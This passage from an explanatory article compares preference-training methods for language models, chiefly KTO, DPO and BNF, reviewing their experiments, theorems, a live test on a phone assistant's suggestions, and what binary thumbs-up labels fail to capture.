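| Loss | 1 − σ(0.3) = 0.43 | σ(−1.0) = 0.27 |
| Strength of the push | 0.024, upwards | 0.020, downwards |
| Change in log-probability after the update | 5.98 | −8.79 |
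| Loss after the update | 0.40 | 0.25 |

KTO's push is strongest (0.025) when an answer is at the reference point, and it weakens above and below that point. For an answer marked good that is 50 below the reference point, the push is only 0.0007. This limits the damage from wrong labels, since an answer the model has learned to avoid may have been marked good by a misclick. But KTO can also neglect correct examples that are hard to learn.

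The reference point is meant to prevent the model from lowering its loss through crude changes. If training raises A's value from 5 to 7 but also raises the reference point from 2 to 4, A's loss stays the same. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what sets A apart from other answers.

KTO should be less prone than DPO to likelihood displacement, because a good label always pushes up the probability of its answer. But Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, good answers can still lose probability along with bad ones.

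### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against answers from the datasets. When both methods followed supervised training, KTO was about as good as DPO at every size. Without supervised training, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant for two. A simpler method, which gave every good answer a reward of 1 and every bad one −1, matched DPO on all but the largest model.

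Two later tests included a version of KTO that used only one answer to each prompt. The first three rows of the table give results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. The last row gives results for Mistral-7B trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by volunteers.

| Test | DPO | KTO, all answers | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
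| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| Questions in several languages (TydiQA) | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| Win rate against OpenAssistant's answers | 60.0% | 65.2% | 63.1% |

The mathematics score had been 39.0 before preference training, so DPO barely changed it. KTO's score ranged from 43.0 to 54.0 as the researchers varied $\beta$ and the weight on good answers, so its lead over DPO could have been from 3 to 14 points.

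On OpenAssistant, using one answer per prompt cut the training data by 72%, but KTO had a slightly higher win rate than DPO. The 90% margins of error are nearly four points either way, so that lead could be chance. The evidence for KTO is stronger when it trains on all the answers. When people judged 214 answers from each model, the win rate was 72.9% for KTO and 62.1% for DPO.

The researchers also removed up to 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full dataset. This result matters to companies whose users complain far more often than they praise.

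However, the researchers made all of these labels by splitting preference pairs, not by having people judge single answers. They marked each chosen answer as good and each rejected one as bad, an assumption they call naive. Two answers that deserve scores of 9 and 8 become a good example and a bad one, and so do two that deserve 2 and 1. Even when KTO used only one answer per prompt, that answer's label came from a comparison with another. Meta's test of reward models trained on single answers has the same weakness.

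The experiments therefore show that a model can learn from comparisons without seeing the two answers together. They provide little evidence about labels that people give to one answer at a time. Those labels might be worse, because users are careless, or better, because people wouldn't have to label an excellent answer as bad.

### What do KTO's theorems prove?

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theorems to help explain why KTO did so well. By the first, adding the same constant to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt changes neither the comparisons between them nor the best model under RLHF. But it can change how much people value the answers if they judge each one against a fixed reference point.

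Suppose the reference point is 5 and an answer with reward $r$ has a value of $\sigma(r-5)$.

| Rewards of the two answers | Chance that the first wins | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 73% | 0.98 and 0.95 |
| 2 and 1 | 73% | 0.05 and 0.02 |

The two rows produce the same comparisons, although people would be happy with both answers in the first row and neither in the second. The proof requires the reference point to stay at 5 when the rewards shift. If people's expectations shifted by the same amount, the two rows would have the same values.

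The researchers suggest that this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger when people were the judges. That seems doubtful, because KTO's labels in that test came from the same kind of rankings as DPO's and so also lacked information about level.

The second theorem concerns contradictory labels. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and a share $p$ of annotators prefer A. With unlimited data, DPO ends at

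$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

If 60% of people prefer A to B and $\beta$ is 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of A by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to give B as A, the trained model would still favour B, even though most people prefer A. The theorem shows that a KTO update always raises the odds of A in this situation, provided good and bad answers have equal weight and the reference point stays fixed during the update.

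The comparison is uneven because it sets DPO's final result against the direction of a single KTO step. DPO also moves towards A at the start of training. The theorem doesn't show where KTO would end up, or how long it would take to overcome a strong initial preference for B.

Siding with the majority isn't always right either, since people who disagree may simply want different answers. KTO's developers acknowledge that it resolves such conflicts in the majority's favour, which many theories of fairness would reject.

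### Other losses for single answers

Mao and colleagues propose the Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF) loss, which limits the runaway push on each word separately. The push weakens as usual when training raises a word's probability, but it also shrinks in proportion to that probability when training lowers it below its starting value. For a word that starts at 50%, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.05 by the time the probability reaches 5%, where the ordinary loss would give 0.95. BNF needs no reference point and has no $\beta$ to tune.

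The researchers trained three models on preference pairs labelled by a reward model, using prompts from UltraFeedback. The table covers the two models for which they also report KTO results. Its first two rows are tests of answers to users' questions, and the last two are mathematics tests.

| Test (Llama-3-8B / Mistral-7B) | Before | DPO | KTO | BNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, corrected for length | 33.9 / 19.2 | 60.4 / 29.8 | 45.4 / 27.8 | 54.8 / 35.2 |
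| WildBench | 29.2 / 25.6 | 39.5 / 29.7 | 34.7 / 30.2 | 37.5 / 31.1 |
| GSM8K | 78.5 / 42.7 | 70.5 / 42.2 | 78.8 / 42.6 | 77.0 / 39.7 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 6.8 / 3.9 | 8.5 / 3.1 | 10.0 / 2.9 | 9.3 / 2.6 |

Neither loss for single answers is better overall. BNF beat KTO in all four question-answering results, while KTO beat BNF in six of eight reasoning results, counting tests of code and general knowledge that are not in the table. The table weakens the claim that KTO matches DPO. Llama-3 scored 15 points lower on Arena-Hard with KTO than with DPO, although it kept much more of its mathematical ability with KTO.

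#### Does BNF still benefit from pairs?

BNF can train on any mixture of pairs and single answers. To test whether pairs help, Mao and colleagues randomly hid one of the two answers for some or all prompts and retrained Llama-3.

| Prompts with both answers | Share of answers kept | Arena-Hard | WildBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 54.8 | 37.5 | 77.0 |
| 50% | 75% | 53.5 | 36.7 | 76.4 |
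| 25% | 62.5% | 51.5 | 36.2 | 77.9 |
| 0% | 50% | 49.3 | 36.0 | 80.1 |

Question answering improved steadily as the share of pairs rose. Even with no pairs, the model kept about three-quarters of the gain on Arena-Hard and did better at mathematics. But hiding an answer also removes it from the training data, so the bottom row has half as much data as the top one, and the test can't separate the effect of pairing from the effect of having more answers. A fairer test would compare 10,000 prompts with two answers each against 20,000 prompts with one.

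### When is a comparison worth more than a label?

*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) uses examples from statistics to prove that neither single labels nor pairwise preferences are always more informative. For example, a program might draw numbers from a bell curve whose centre is unknown. An annotator who knows the centre labels a number good if it is close enough to the centre, and prefers the closer of two numbers.

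Each label can narrow the range where the centre could lie. If "close enough" means within 1 and the annotator calls 3.2 good, the centre must lie between 2.2 and 4.2. With $n$ labelled numbers, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ when averaging the numbers without labels. With labels, a hundred times as much data therefore makes the estimate about a hundred times as accurate, rather than ten times.

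Labels become useless if the standard is too strict or too lenient. In one example, the curve has its ends cut off and the annotator calls every number good. Comparisons still work in this example. If the annotator prefers 2 to 6, the curve's centre must be below their midpoint, 4. Labels can also reveal nothing even when annotators use both of them.

The opposite happens with waiting times. Suppose the times follow an exponential distribution, in which shorter waits are always more likely, and the annotator rates a wait by how likely it is. The shorter of two waits then wins every comparison, whatever the average wait, so comparisons give no information about the average. Labels do give information, because the longest wait labelled good depends on the average. Under one standard for "good", that limit is 2 minutes if the average wait is 1 minute, and 1.35 minutes if the average is 30 seconds.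 Two different averages can share the same limit, but the times themselves show which average is right.

Both situations plausibly arise with chatbots. If nearly every answer deserves a thumbs-up, only a comparison can separate the excellent ones from the good ones. A company that needs to know which answers are acceptable needs labels, even if everyone agrees on their order.

However, the mathematics doesn't extend to language models. The fast $1/n$ rate requires noiseless labels, and the researchers show that standard methods return to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when labels have the kind of noise that Bradley-Terry assumes. The examples also don't show which situation is more common.

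### A few pairs and many single answers

Developers can combine both kinds of data. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used 611 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 single answers from UltraChat, a set of conversations that developers normally train models to imitate. At the paper's price of \$10 to \$30 per expert comparison, 611 pairs would cost about \$6,000 to \$18,000, and a set the size of UltraFeedback would cost at least \$600,000.

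Nobody had labelled the single answers, so the method labels them itself:

1. It scores answers by the average log-probability of their words under the model in training.
2. It finds the threshold that best separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones in the pairs.
3. It marks single answers above the threshold as good and the rest as bad.
4. It trains on both kinds of data, at first only on the pairs and then increasingly on the single answers.

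The model and the threshold change during training, so the labels can change too. The next table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length. The first column of results uses 1% of UltraFeedback's pairs and the second uses 10%.

| Model and method | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| Mistral-7B, KTO | 16.4% | 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B, mixed method | 26.7% | 30.0% |
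| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, KTO | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, mixed method | 14.8% | 20.7% |

The gain for Mistral was large. For Llama-3 with 611 pairs, the mixed method only matched the best existing method tested, which reached 14.9%.

It is also unclear how much the machine-made labels contributed, because the mixed method had over 20,000 more answers to learn from than DPO, which trained only on the pairs. For example, one test question was how to sew a button on a shirt. UltraChat contained detailed instructions for this, and the trained model gave a similar list of steps, which it could have learned by imitation, without preference labels.

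A toy experiment in the same paper raises the same suspicion. The researchers trained a small model to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, then swapped the labels on half of the pairs so that they favoured neither choice. With ten such pairs, the mixed method was still right 75.7% of the time, so something other than the preference labels must have helped.

The method also applies one threshold to every prompt, although scores learned from pairs aren't reliably comparable between prompts. The paper proves that a good threshold exists if the scores of chosen and rejected answers are far enough apart, but a developer with few pairs can't assume that they are.

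### KTO on the clicks of a phone assistant

*ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence about KTO closest to real use. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model for Xiaobu, a phone assistant from the Chinese company OPPO, which has over 150 million monthly users. After each reply, the model suggests what the user might ask next. For example, a user who had dropped a phone in water clicked the suggestion "Help me clean the speaker."

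The assistant shows one set of suggestions in each situation, so the company had no second set to compare it with. A set counted as good if the user clicked any suggestion and bad if the user clicked none. Because people ignore suggestions for many reasons, the researchers adjusted the weight of each example:

- A click counts for more if the user seldom clicks, and a non-click counts for more if the user often does. These weights stay between 0.75 and 1.25.
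- A click on a suggestion that operates the phone, such as freeing up storage, can count up to 2.25 times as much as an ordinary example.
- Suggestions of that kind that nobody clicked count for nothing.

The last rule keeps the model from suggesting phone functions too rarely. It also means that the company, rather than its users, decided how to interpret cases where users don't respond.

From 21 to 27 April 2026, the researchers gave each of four versions 5% of the assistant's traffic. An AI judge checked 1,000 suggestions from each version for relevance to the conversation.

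| Version | Clicks | Click-through rate | Relevant suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,063,499 | 30.95% | 97.1% |
| Imitation of clicked suggestions | 1,069,529 | 30.98% | 95.9% |
| Plain KTO | 1,100,807 | 31.67% | 95.6% |
| KTO with adjusted weights | 1,113,871 | 31.98% | 95.7% |

The full system got 4.74% more clicks than the original model. Plain KTO accounted for most of this, with a gain of 3.5%, and the adjusted weights added another 1.2%. Imitating the clicked suggestions raised clicks by only 0.6%, which suggests that the model trained with KTO learned something useful from the suggestions people ignored.

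In a second test the following week, the benefit of the weights was 8.2%. The paper gives no margins of error, and the two estimates differ so much that the size of the effect is uncertain. However, there is some evidence that the weights corrected a real bias. Among people who seldom click, plain KTO lowered the click-through rate from 9.39% to 9.04%, while the full system raised it slightly, to 9.45%.

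The live test shows that KTO can learn from single labels that users produce without being asked. But clicks were both the training signal and the measure of success, so the test can't show whether the suggestions helped. The small fall in relevance may be a warning sign, although with samples of 1,000 it could also be chance. The researchers also had no pairs, so they couldn't test whether training on comparisons would have worked better.

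### What a thumbs-up leaves out

A binary label is supposed to show whether an answer is good, which a comparison can't do. But people have different standards. In the style of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that person $i$ calls an answer good could be

$$p_i(\text{good}\mid x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - t_i(x)\big)$$

where $t_i(x)$ is the standard that this person applies to this prompt. An answer with a reward of 2 gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time from someone with a standard of 1, and 27% of the time from someone with a standard of 3. In a comparison, the same person judges both answers, so $t_i(x)$ cancels.

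Jourdan and Flammarion show that an unknown standard for a good answer needn't be a problem if all users share it. Any answer marked good must then be better than any marked bad, so a developer can turn the labels into comparisons. But if one user is lenient and another strict, the lenient user may mark an answer good that is worse than one the strict user marks bad.

The standard also has to suit the model, since an answer that improves a weak model can make a strong one worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested a version of KTO that uses pairs but still pushes each chosen answer above the reference point. When weaker models had written most of the chosen answers, this version lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score on difficult questions by 2.9 points, a larger drop than DPO caused. When GPT-4 Turbo had improved the chosen answers, the same version raised the score by 0.8 points, while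 DPO lowered it. A company that trains a new model on an old model's thumbs-up ratings could therefore be teaching the new model to imitate the old one.

Binary labels don't show how good or bad an answer is either. A user may give the same thumbs-up to a passable answer and a superb one, and the same thumbs-down to an answer with a typo and one that recommends a dangerous dose. KTO could give some examples more weight than others, as Xiaobu's developers did, but the information needed to set those weights has to come from something other than the user's click.

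The second answer in a pair is the hardest part to replace because it acts as a control. Suppose a chatbot gives short answers to simple questions and long ones to questions about tax. People with simple questions are easier to satisfy, so short answers get more thumbs-up ratings, even if everyone with a tax question prefers the long ones. A model trained on these labels could learn to shorten its tax advice. Pairwise comparison prevents this because both answers respond to the same question from the same person. KTO's reference point can't correct for differences between questions, because all the prompts in a batch share it.

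A company could get a similar control without asking anyone to compare answers. It could randomly show each user with a tax question either a short or a long answer, then compare how often each length gets a thumbs-up. That would show which length people prefer on average, but not which answer suits a particular question.
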